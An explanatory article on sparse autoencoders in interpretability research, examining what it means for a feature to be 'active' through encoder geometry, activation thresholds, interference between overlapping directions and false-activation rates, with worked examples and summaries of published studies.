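# When a sparse autoencoder feature counts as active: activations, noise and thresholds

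## Sparse autoencoders and the question of when a feature is active

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to represent the internal activity of a larger one using only a few active units out of thousands or millions. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal parts, and most work with them concerns language models. Researchers call the units features. Many features have labels in ordinary language, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and much of the literature consists of statements that a feature was active on some text. How informative these statements are depends on what "active" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

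### Directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often take this vector from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds to.

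Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the coordinates. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a property of the text by adding some amount of that property's direction to the vector. If two properties are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the vector contains a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are their directions. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that single directions describe badly.

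A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). In superposition, a model uses this extra room to represent more properties than it has dimensions, with directions that overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition on purpose by training tiny networks to pass five synthetic properties through two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

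When a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the exact condition for this kind of toy network. If two directions overlap, measuring along one gives a faint signal even when only the other's property is present. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and argue that it does little harm when properties are rare, because rare properties seldom occur together.

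It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Superposition predicts neurons that respond to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when a network has as many neurons as properties, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. So researchers have to infer the "underlying direction" for a property, meaning the one the model itself uses, and nobody has a list of the true directions to check against.

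### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE tries to recover those directions from the activity vectors alone. It has two layers. The encoder takes the vector x and gives each feature a number, its activation, by measuring how well x matches a direction that the feature has learned and setting negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

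Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, b is a constant vector, and m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. A feature with activation zero adds nothing to the sum.

Training adjusts the directions and constants to make the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Training needs both terms, because with the penalty alone the SAE could switch every feature off. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE trained only on reconstruction error could reproduce its input without separating anything meaningful. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could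 lower it by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match, which would leave x̂ unchanged.

Researchers would like to penalise the number of features that are on. But that number stays the same when an activation moves from 0.31 to 0.30, so gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn, cannot use it to tell which way to go. The standard penalty therefore grows with the size of the activations. Shu and colleagues point out that setting negative values to zero does not remove small positive ones. The penalty on a small value is also small, so a feature can stay slightly on across many inputs if this improves the reconstruction a little. Some later designs, including JumpReLU and TopK, replace or supplement this arrangement with a cut-off inside the SAE.

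The catalogues can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer model that had 512 neurons in the layer they studied. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones.

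Neither part of the training objective refers to concepts, so an SAE's features come without labels. A person or another language model labels a feature after training, usually by reading the passages on which the feature is most strongly active and identifying what they have in common. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, distinguishes a feature, which is a number that a network computes, from a concept, which is a characteristic that an input has or lacks. A feature is interpretable to the extent that its number tracks one characteristic.

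### On and off, present and absent

Take a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Sentences about the bridge give it an activation of around 10. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower, with no mention of San Francisco, gives it 0.3. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is not, since Templeton and colleagues found that a real feature with this meaning responds weakly to other monuments. If "on" means any value above zero, every token falls into one of four cells:

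| | Concept present in the text | Concept absent from the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature on** | A: the bridge, activation 10 | B: the Eiffel Tower, activation 0.3 |
| **Feature off** | C: the bridge, activation 0 | D: a soup recipe, activation 0 |

A, B, C and D are the numbers of tokens in each cell. *Specificity* is A/(A+B), or how often the concept is present when the feature is on. *Sensitivity* is A/(A+C), or how often the feature is on when the concept is present. When researchers score a feature as a classifier, they call these precision and recall. *Density* is the share of all tokens on which the feature is on, (A+B)/(A+B+C+D), and can be measured without judging whether a concept is present. *L0* is the average number of features in the whole SAE that are on per token, which equals the sum of all the densities. The largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs has 33.5 million features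 and an L0 below 300, so the average feature is on for less than one token in 110,000.

In medical statistics, "specificity" means D/(B+D), the share of concept-free cases that the test correctly leaves alone. For rare concepts, this can differ widely from specificity in the interpretability sense, which is the share of a feature's active tokens that contain the concept. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so its specificity in the interpretability sense was 81%. Its medical specificity would be above 99.9%, because almost all tokens are not Arabic and the feature is zero on almost all of those.

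Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity. Measuring specificity only requires looking at passages where the feature is active, whereas measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of passages that contain the concept, collected without using the feature to find them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model read a feature's activating passages and write ten similar ones, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model does not seem to explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real activating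 text, compared with 83% of the real passages. The study leaves out rare features and features that fail on shortened versions of their own examples, so its rates may not hold for SAEs in general.

At least some of these misses are due to absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that can stay off on "short" while a feature for that particular word turns on. An activation of zero is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing, and cell C can hold more tokens than one would expect from a clean label.

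All four cells depend on the cut-off above which an activation counts as active. If a researcher counts only activations above 1, the Eiffel Tower sentence moves from B to D, as does any other weak response to the wrong monument. Weak responses to the bridge move from A to C. Raising the cut-off can never increase sensitivity, density or L0. It increases specificity if the tokens that no longer count as active are less likely to contain the concept than the ones that still do.

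### What "the feature is active" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a feature is active when its activation is above zero. This is the most common technical definition. Templeton and colleagues use it, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write it as fᵢ > 0 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, but warn that a feature is only a candidate unit of analysis and may not match any concept. The claim is about arithmetic inside the SAE, so anyone with the weights can check it. By this definition, the bridge feature is active on the Eiffel Tower sentence.

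Other researchers call a feature active when its activation is above some cut-off. *ConceptGuard* (2025), a system for detecting attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, sets a separate cut-off for each feature to distinguish noise from what it calls meaningful firing. This too is easy to check once the cut-off is public. But the result depends on the cut-off the analyst chooses. With a cut-off of 1, the bridge feature counts as inactive on the same sentence, even though its activation has not changed.

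Readers usually care about a further claim, that the model is representing the concept. This claim is about the language model, and the SAE is at best an instrument for testing it. Philosophers have proposed conditions for such a claim to be true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports two from earlier work by Harding: the pattern of activity must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. *Use and usability* (2026) supports the second condition on the grounds that information does not help explain what the system does if an outside observer can decode it but it never reaches the rest of the system.

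An SAE's activation cannot meet the use condition by itself, because the language model never receives the SAE's output in ordinary operation. Its later layers read x, and they might use a direction in x that the feature matches, well or badly. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that have no bearing on how the network functions, and tested for this by changing feature activations and observing the model's output. Which features an SAE learns is also somewhat arbitrary. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

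The table compares the feature with the text, but the representation claim is about the model, which can misrepresent the text. Some philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this idea to a neural network that gives a wrong answer because it treats two different inputs as the same. *Representation in large language models* does not include this requirement in its own list. In the Eiffel Tower example, the table puts the activation of 0.3 in cell B, where it counts against the feature's specificity whatever its cause. But if the model has mixed up the two landmarks, the feature accurately reflects the model's error, whereas if the 0.3 is interference, the model is not representing the bridge at all.

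Ordinary usage does not distinguish these meanings. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE's output as indicating which directions are active for a given input. If "active" means nonzero, that description is true by definition, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding about the model. The question is when a nonzero activation, or one above a chosen cut-off, justifies the claim that the model is representing the concept.

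### Where the answer makes a difference

To label features, Tian and colleagues followed common practice and collected fifteen example passages for each one. Ten had the strongest activations in the sample, and the other five were chosen in a way that favoured strong activations. A label based on these examples describes the top of the feature's range, so applying it to an activation of 0.3 is an extrapolation.

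Counts of active features ignore the size of each activation, so an activation of 0.01 adds as much to L0 as an activation of 10. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and about 65% of the features in their largest SAE met that definition. A single weak activation would have been enough to exclude a feature from that group. Specificity and sensitivity scores also depend on the cut-off, so two groups can publish different figures for the same feature even if they agree on every measurement.

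Whether a feature counts as active matters most when someone uses features to infer what a model is representing. Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition would make it possible to monitor a network for a particular feature, and Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring much from the existence of such features, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. An auditor who sees a deception feature at 0.3 has to determine first whether the model is representing deception there at all.

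## How the encoder turns similarity into an activation

To judge what an activation of 0.3 means, it helps to know how the encoder arrives at the number. For a single feature, the encoder that Bricken and colleagues used computes

f(x) = ReLU(w · (x − b_dec) + b)

Many later SAEs use this formula or a close variant.

### The formula term by term

The encoder first subtracts a constant vector, b_dec, from the token's vector x, so it measures x from b_dec rather than from zero. The decoder formula above called this vector b, but here b is a different constant. Bricken and colleagues initially set b_dec to the geometric median of their data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and training then adjusted it.

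The feature's encoder direction, w, has one learned weight for each coordinate of x. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching coordinate of x − b_dec and adds the results. It is large and positive if x − b_dec points in much the same direction as w, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if they point away from each other.

The encoder then adds the bias b, a single learned number per feature, to get each feature's pre-activation. ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero.

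Some SAEs leave out the subtraction. Templeton and colleagues apply the encoder directly to x, as do O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on vectors that summarise scientific abstracts. Such an encoder can compute the same functions, because

w · (x − b_dec) + b = w · x + (b − w · b_dec)

and the last bracket is just another constant. But a bias of −4 in one SAE may already include a correction that another SAE makes separately, so their biases are not directly comparable.

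### The bias as a cut-off on similarity

A dot product combines two lengths and an angle:

w · (x − b_dec) = ‖w‖ ‖x − b_dec‖ cos θ

Here ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of the encoder direction, ‖x − b_dec‖ is the length of the input measured from the reference point, and θ is the angle between these two vectors. The cosine of θ is the usual measure of similarity between directions because it ignores length. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

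A feature is on when its pre-activation is above zero, which means that

cos θ > −b / (‖w‖ ‖x − b_dec‖)

A negative bias sets a minimum cosine similarity for the feature to turn on, and this minimum is lower for longer token vectors. Suppose a feature has an encoder norm of 1 and a bias of −4, and a token's vector has a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.3 with the encoder direction. The dot product is 1 × 20 × 0.3 = 6, and adding the bias gives an activation of 2. At this length, the feature turns on when the cosine exceeds 4/20 = 0.2. At a length of 30, the minimum drops to 4/30, or about 0.133.

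| Length of x − b_dec | Cosine above which the feature is on | Activation at cosine 0.15 | Activation at cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.133 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 |

The value 2 appears twice in the table, once for a vector of length 20 and once for a vector twice as long with half the cosine. The activation alone is not enough to tell which vector produced it.

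In a space with many dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is a strong match, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Vectors in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, have 2,304 coordinates. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, positive or negative, so a cut-off of 0.2 is about ten times as large as is typical for random directions.

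The cosine needed to activate the feature depends on the input's length, but the distance needed along w does not. In the example, the feature is on for every vector beyond a flat boundary at right angles to w, 4 units from b_dec. The token's vector extends 20 × 0.3 = 6 units along w, 2 units past the boundary. In general, the boundary is −b/‖w‖ units from b_dec, and the activation is ‖w‖ times the distance past it. With a positive bias, the boundary is on the other side of b_dec, so the feature is on even for vectors at right angles to w.

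An activation is the feature's weight in the decoder's sum. It differs from a cosine because it has no upper limit, and it is not proportional to the cosine either. In the example, doubling the cosine from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the activation from 2 to 8. An activation is also not a probability, since nothing in training ties its value to how often a concept is present.

### How the length of the input matters

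Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that the encoder should depend much less on the length of its input. Many current language models use RMSNorm to rescale each vector to a standard length before passing it to a component. An SAE on the residual stream receives the vector before this rescaling. If two vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, the model's next component receives almost the same input from both, but the dot product in the SAE's encoder is twice as large for the longer one. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of random pairs of token vectors, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

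They then trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and changed only the encoder's score. Their version multiplies the cosine by ‖x − b_dec‖ᵃ, where the exponent a is learned during training. At a = 1 this is the ordinary dot product, up to a constant factor, and at a = 0 length has no effect. When all features shared one exponent, its learned value was about 0.26. With that exponent, increasing the length from 20 to 30 would lower the cut-off in the example from 0.2 to about 0.18, compared with 0.133 for the dot product. Training started from a = 0, so the low value may partly reflect the starting point.

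In the standard SAE, 55,789 of the 64,450 features in use had no close match in the alternative one. About 86% of these unmatched features' nonzero activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the features mostly detect vector length. When they used the best single feature to recognise a labelled concept, accuracy over eight datasets averaged 81% for the alternative SAE and 67% for the standard one.

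This is good evidence that length can decide which features are on, but the 86% is probably a poor guide to SAEs in general. These SAEs used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens and so gives long vectors a further advantage. A language model judged roughly 20% of the features in each SAE interpretable, which is hard to explain if most of the standard SAE's features detect only length. Naihin and Stambler did not test SAEs whose sparsity comes from a penalty, and their method lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use an older kind of normalisation.

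A few tokens have extremely long vectors. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, in ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. The cause is a small number of huge values, often at particular positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduced that direction's share from 97% to 3%. If the vector at such a position were 100 times as long as the one in the example, the feature would turn on above a cosine of 0.002, a tenth of the typical size of the cosine between random directions. Unless training had turned the encoder direction away from that vector, the feature would have almost a 50% chance of being on there, whatever the text was about.

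### Why the encoder and decoder directions differ

The cosine in the formula is between the input and the encoder direction. The calculation does not use the decoder direction, which researchers usually treat as the feature's direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing into it. The two tasks require different directions whenever features overlap.

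Suppose two features have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. A token has only the second property, with a strength of 5, so its vector is 5d₂ = (3, 4). If the first feature also used d₁ as its encoder direction, its dot product with this vector would be 3, even though the first property is absent. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) avoids this, because its dot product with (3, 4) is 0, while its dot product with 5d₁ = (5, 0) is still 5. The decoder direction must still be d₁, because that is what the first property adds to the vector, so the best directions for detecting and rebuilding the property are about 37 degrees apart. With more features than dimensions, no encoder direction can be at right angles to all the other features' decoder directions, so some interference remains.

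Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern in their SAE, where three features for different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text, had similar decoder directions but encoder directions that were further apart. In 2023 Neel Nanda replicated part of their work and found a median cosine of only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. His explanation, in a comment published with the original paper, was that the encoder minimises interference from similar features while the decoder approximates the true direction regardless of interference.

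Later SAEs show the same mismatch, though it is mostly smaller. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, and about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B had much lower values in all layers. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found typical angles that ranged from 25 to 50 degrees across many collections of SAEs. These studies used different models and averages, so they do not show that the mismatch has shrunk since 2023.

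Zhang and Wang also found that encoder and decoder directions were typically 82 to 88 degrees from the input vectors, and that encoder directions were 88 to 93 degrees from the average input. They reason that an encoder direction close to the average input would keep its feature on almost all the time, so the need for sparsity pushes encoder directions towards a right angle to it. The reasoning is sound, but the angles are weak evidence for it, because a random direction in a space with this many dimensions would also be within a few degrees of a right angle to the average input.

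Because of the mismatch, a feature's decoder direction doesn't reliably predict when the feature is active. In the two-dimensional example, the token's vector has a cosine of 0.6 with d₁, yet the first feature's dot product is zero. Zhang and Wang found a real case in an SAE for Pythia-160M, another small language model. Two features had decoder directions with a cosine of 0.76, but one was active on "they" and the other on "he" and "she", and in a fresh sample of text they were never active on the same token. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that in SAEs that keep only the largest pre-activations, a decoder direction can even match its target well while the feature almost never turns on, because other features have larger pre-activations.

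### Why raw activations are not comparable

An SAE can multiply a feature's activations by a positive number and divide its decoder direction by the same number without changing the reconstructed vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes this rescaling. The rescaling also multiplies the encoder direction and bias by that number, so the feature stays active on exactly the same tokens. Good reconstruction therefore does not determine how large an activation should be, and researchers need a convention to set the scale.

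Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and defined a feature's activation as the encoder's output multiplied by the decoder norm, f(x)‖d‖. Under both conventions, the activation is the length of the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. It is also the size of the change when a researcher switches the feature off by subtracting that vector from the residual stream, as Liu and Deng did to test what features do. Without such a convention, a feature with a larger encoder output can contribute a shorter vector. For example, a feature with an encoder output of 2 and a decoder norm of 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1, while a feature with an output of 0.5 and a decoder norm of 3 contributes one of length 1.5.

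These lengths depend on how researchers scaled the inputs. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all their vectors by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, this would give a typical length of 48. With a typical length of 1 and the SAE's biases rescaled to match, the same features would be active on every token, but their activations would be 48 times smaller. Multiplying by one constant preserves the relative differences in length between tokens, so the cut-off on the cosine still varies. O'Neill and colleagues instead gave their inputs a mean of zero and a variance of one.

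Two SAEs trained on the same inputs can assign different activations to the same content. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained from different random starting points often reconstructed the dominant direction from different sets of features. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel out. A feature that points only partly along the direction needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount, so the size of the activations depends partly on which solution the training run reached.

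Within one SAE, features also have different maximum activations. The maximum depends on the feature's encoder norm and bias, and on the cosines and lengths of the vectors that match it best. An activation of 1 is a tenth of the maximum for a feature that peaks at 10, but two thirds for one that peaks at 1.5. Zhang and Wang measured total activation, not maxima, and found that 3.3% of the features in the median SAE supplied half of the activation. A feature's total can be large because the feature is active often or because it activates strongly.

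### A single cut-off for all features

Suppose an analyst counts a feature as active only when its activation is above some value t. The condition on the cosine becomes

cos θ > (t − b) / (‖w‖ ‖x − b_dec‖)

With t = 1 and an input length of 20, the feature in the worked example counts as active only if its cosine is above 0.25, up from 0.2. Suppose a second feature is identical except that its encoder direction and bias are a quarter of the size and its decoder direction is four times as long. It contributes the same vector to every reconstruction, but because its encoder norm is 0.25 and its bias is −1, its cosine must be above (1 + 1)/(0.25 × 20) = 0.4 to exceed the same cut-off. On the original token, where the cosine is 0.3, the first feature has an activation of 2 and the second has an activation of 0.5, so only the first counts as active.

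Multiplying activations by the decoder norm removes this discrepancy but does not correct for input scaling or different maxima. In one SAE for a Pythia model, Zhang and Wang found that 10.18% of the features had activations above 0.01 on more than 90% of inputs. Before comparing this percentage with another SAE's, a researcher would need to check that 0.01 is equally small on both scales.

A cut-off of zero is unaffected by the scale of a feature's activations, because multiplying a number by a positive constant doesn't change its sign. However, the cosine similarity needed to exceed zero varies with the feature's bias and the length of the token's vector. A positive cut-off has the same limitation, and it also treats features differently according to the scale of their activations. Setting the cut-off as a fraction of each feature's maximum activation removes the dependence on scale, but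 a long vector can still exceed it with a lower cosine similarity than a short one would need.

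## How interference produces small activations when the concept is absent

In the two-property example, an encoder direction equal to d₁ had a dot product of 3 with a token that had only the second property. Real tokens have many properties, and each one adds a small amount to the pre-activation of every feature whose encoder direction is not exactly at right angles to that property's direction. A short calculation gives the likely size of the total and the number of features it would turn on by accident.

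### The sum of many small overlaps

Suppose that k properties are present in a token, with underlying directions u₁ to uₖ and strengths a₁ to aₖ. Measured from b_dec, the token's vector is

x − b_dec = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₖuₖ + r

where r is whatever these directions leave unexplained. For a feature whose own property is absent, the dot product with this vector is

w · (x − b_dec) = a₁(w · u₁) + a₂(w · u₂) + … + aₖ(w · uₖ) + w · r

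The terms on the right-hand side are unrelated to the feature's own property, but they rarely cancel exactly. The remainder is interference plus a contribution from r.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that all k properties have strength 1, that w and the underlying directions have length 1, and that r is zero. It also assumes that the directions are random and independent, which means the encoder has not learned to avoid any of them. It leaves out the bias, which the next step adds.

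We can find the typical size of one overlap by rotating the coordinate axes so that w lies along the first one. The overlap w · u is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's D coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates of a random direction have the same distribution, so each square is 1/D on average. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the full distribution of the squared overlap between two random directions, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2 and mean 1/D. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so a single overlap has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/D.

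The overlaps are independent, so their variances add, and the sum of k overlaps has a variance of k/D and a standard deviation of √(k/D). The sum is approximately normally distributed because it combines many small terms.

If the strengths differ, the sum of their squares replaces k. A property with strength 5 adds as much variance as 25 properties with strength 1, so one strong property can cause most of the interference on a token.

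### How many features turn on by accident

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M use vectors with 768 dimensions. If a token has 50 properties, the standard deviation of the interference in a space of that size is √(50/768), or about 0.26. If the SAE has 16,384 features, one for each property the model can represent, then 16,334 of those properties are absent on this token.

At a cut-off of zero, half of the features whose property is absent are on, because interference is as likely to be positive as negative. A cut-off of 0.5 is almost two standard deviations above zero, so about 2.5% of these features stay on if the interference is normally distributed. A feature whose property is present has a dot product of 1 plus the interference from the other 49 properties, so a high cut-off also removes some correct activations.

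| Cut-off on the dot product | Absent features above it | Present features below it (of 50) | Share of active features whose property is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 2,700 | 0.07 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 410 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 27 | 8 | 61% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 25 | 97% |

The counts are expected numbers per token, and the last column is specificity pooled over all features. At a cut-off of 0.5, each absent feature has a 2.5% chance of being on, but absent features are so numerous that false activations outnumber correct ones by more than eight to one. The tail of a normal distribution falls steeply, so doubling the cut-off to 1.0 divides the number of false activations by more than 500, but also removes half the correct ones. The best cut-off depends on how a researcher weighs false activations against missed ones.

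In a trained SAE, the bias provides this cut-off and also lowers the values that pass it. With a bias of −0.5, the 410 or so false activations average about 0.1, while the correct ones average about 0.5. Interference therefore produces mostly small activations, but about 27 of the false ones would still exceed 0.25, half the typical value of a correct one.

Real SAEs are much stricter than this. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE has 33.5 million features and an L0 below 300. If interference were normally distributed and equally large for every feature, limiting false activations to 300 per token would require a cut-off about 4.3 standard deviations above zero. The true number of false activations must be lower than 300 if any of the active features are correct.

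Interference is also weaker in models with more dimensions. With 50 properties in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the standard deviation drops to about 0.15, and a cut-off of 0.5 lets through about 6 false activations, compared with 410 in the smaller space. But nobody knows how many properties a real model represents on a typical token. An SAE's L0 is a poor estimate of that number because it depends on the SAE's training settings and already includes any false activations.

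Interference is systematic, because the directions that the calculation treats as random stay fixed once training ends. If a feature's encoder direction overlaps with the direction for legal language, legal language will raise that feature's pre-activation every time it appears. A researcher who collects the feature's weak activations could therefore find a consistent pattern in them, even though the overlap is an accident of how the model packed its directions together.

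### Co-occurring properties and learned encoders

Two of the assumptions are false for real SAEs: properties do not occur independently, and encoder directions are not random.

Interference can be much worse when properties co-occur. Suppose that 10 of the token's 50 properties tend to appear together, and that each has an overlap of 0.1 with the encoder direction of an absent feature. Together they contribute 1.0, as much as the feature's own property would. The other 40 properties are equally likely to raise or lower this total, so a cut-off of 1.0 would count the absent feature as active half the time.

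Training penalizes false activations because they worsen the reconstruction. It therefore tends to turn encoder directions away from the properties that would often cause them, as with the direction (1, −0.75) in the earlier example.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle between two features says little about how much they interfere unless one also knows how the SAE uses them. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

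Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between the two decoder directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of tokens on which both features are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. Two features with an overlap of 0.6 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. Two features with an overlap of only 0.1 can have more, if they are often active together. The three factors, which Costa and Tolooshams call the interference profile, also separate cases that the product alone would merge. With an overlap of 0.1, a pair that is active together on 20% of tokens with an average product of 6 has an effective interference of 0.12, and so does a pair that is active together on 1% of tokens with an average product of 120.

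This quantity measures how pairs of features combine in the reconstruction. For the encoder, Costa and Tolooshams derive a separate result by replacing x in the encoder's formula with the SAE's own reconstruction plus the reconstruction error r. For any active feature, this gives

fᵢ = (wᵢ · dᵢ)fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · dⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢ · r

where the sum runs over all the other active features. They call this the encoder consistency identity, though they write it with everything on one side. It splits an activation into the feature's response to its own decoder direction, the cross-talk from other active features, the bias, and whatever the encoder picks up from the reconstruction error.

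An SAE can keep these terms in balance in several ways. If it has no biases and each encoder direction must equal the matching decoder direction, with a length of 1, training pushes the directions of features that are active together towards right angles. If the SAE has biases, each one can cancel the average cross-talk that its feature receives when active. A shorter encoder direction can reduce the feature's response to all inputs. If the encoder direction can differ from the decoder direction, it can turn away from other features.

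Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M with 40 features active per token. When the encoder and decoder shared directions and the SAE had biases, the learned biases were close to the values that would cancel the average cross-talk. When the encoder could learn its own directions, features that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but each feature's encoder barely responded to the other's decoder direction. In the constrained SAEs, the overlap across all pairs of features grew during training, while effective interference peaked early and then fell.

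So the assumption of random directions probably overstates the interference between features that are often active together. It is less clear what this means for features whose property is absent. Costa and Tolooshams take the set of active features as given and analyse the interactions within it, whereas a false activation is an error in the set itself. Their identity holds whether a feature is active because its property is present or because of interference. The bias can cancel the average interference but not its variation from token to token, which pushes a feature over the cut-off when its property is absent.

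### False activations when the true features are known

Counting false activations requires knowing which properties are present, which is impossible for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use artificial data. Their benchmark has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, the same numbers as in the calculation above, and an average of 34 are active in each sample. Some directions are common, but most are rare. They also have weak random correlations, and 10,880 of them belong to family trees in which a child can only be active when its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

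The vectors have an average length of 28, so the calculation predicts interference with a standard deviation of about 28/√768, or 1.0. A typical direction has a strength of 4 to 5 when active, so the interference is slightly smaller relative to the signal than in the example with 50 properties.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 features, and counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero. They matched each feature to the true direction closest to its decoder direction, then scored it as a detector of that direction using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller SAEs nested inside the full one are also trained, scored best, at about 0.88. When the researchers allowed more features to be active, recall rose and precision fell, as one would expect from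 lowering a cut-off in the presence of noise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a supervised linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common directions. Much like an SAE's encoder, each probe computes a dot product and applies a cut-off, but it learns from labelled examples. The probes reached an average precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974, so for common directions, a single well-chosen direction and cut-off can avoid most of the interference in this data. The SAEs' shortfall seems to come more from having to discover the directions without labels, and from having only a quarter as many features as there are directions, which encourages them to mix several directions in one feature. The comparison is not exact, because the SAEs' features did not necessarily match the same 4,096 directions.

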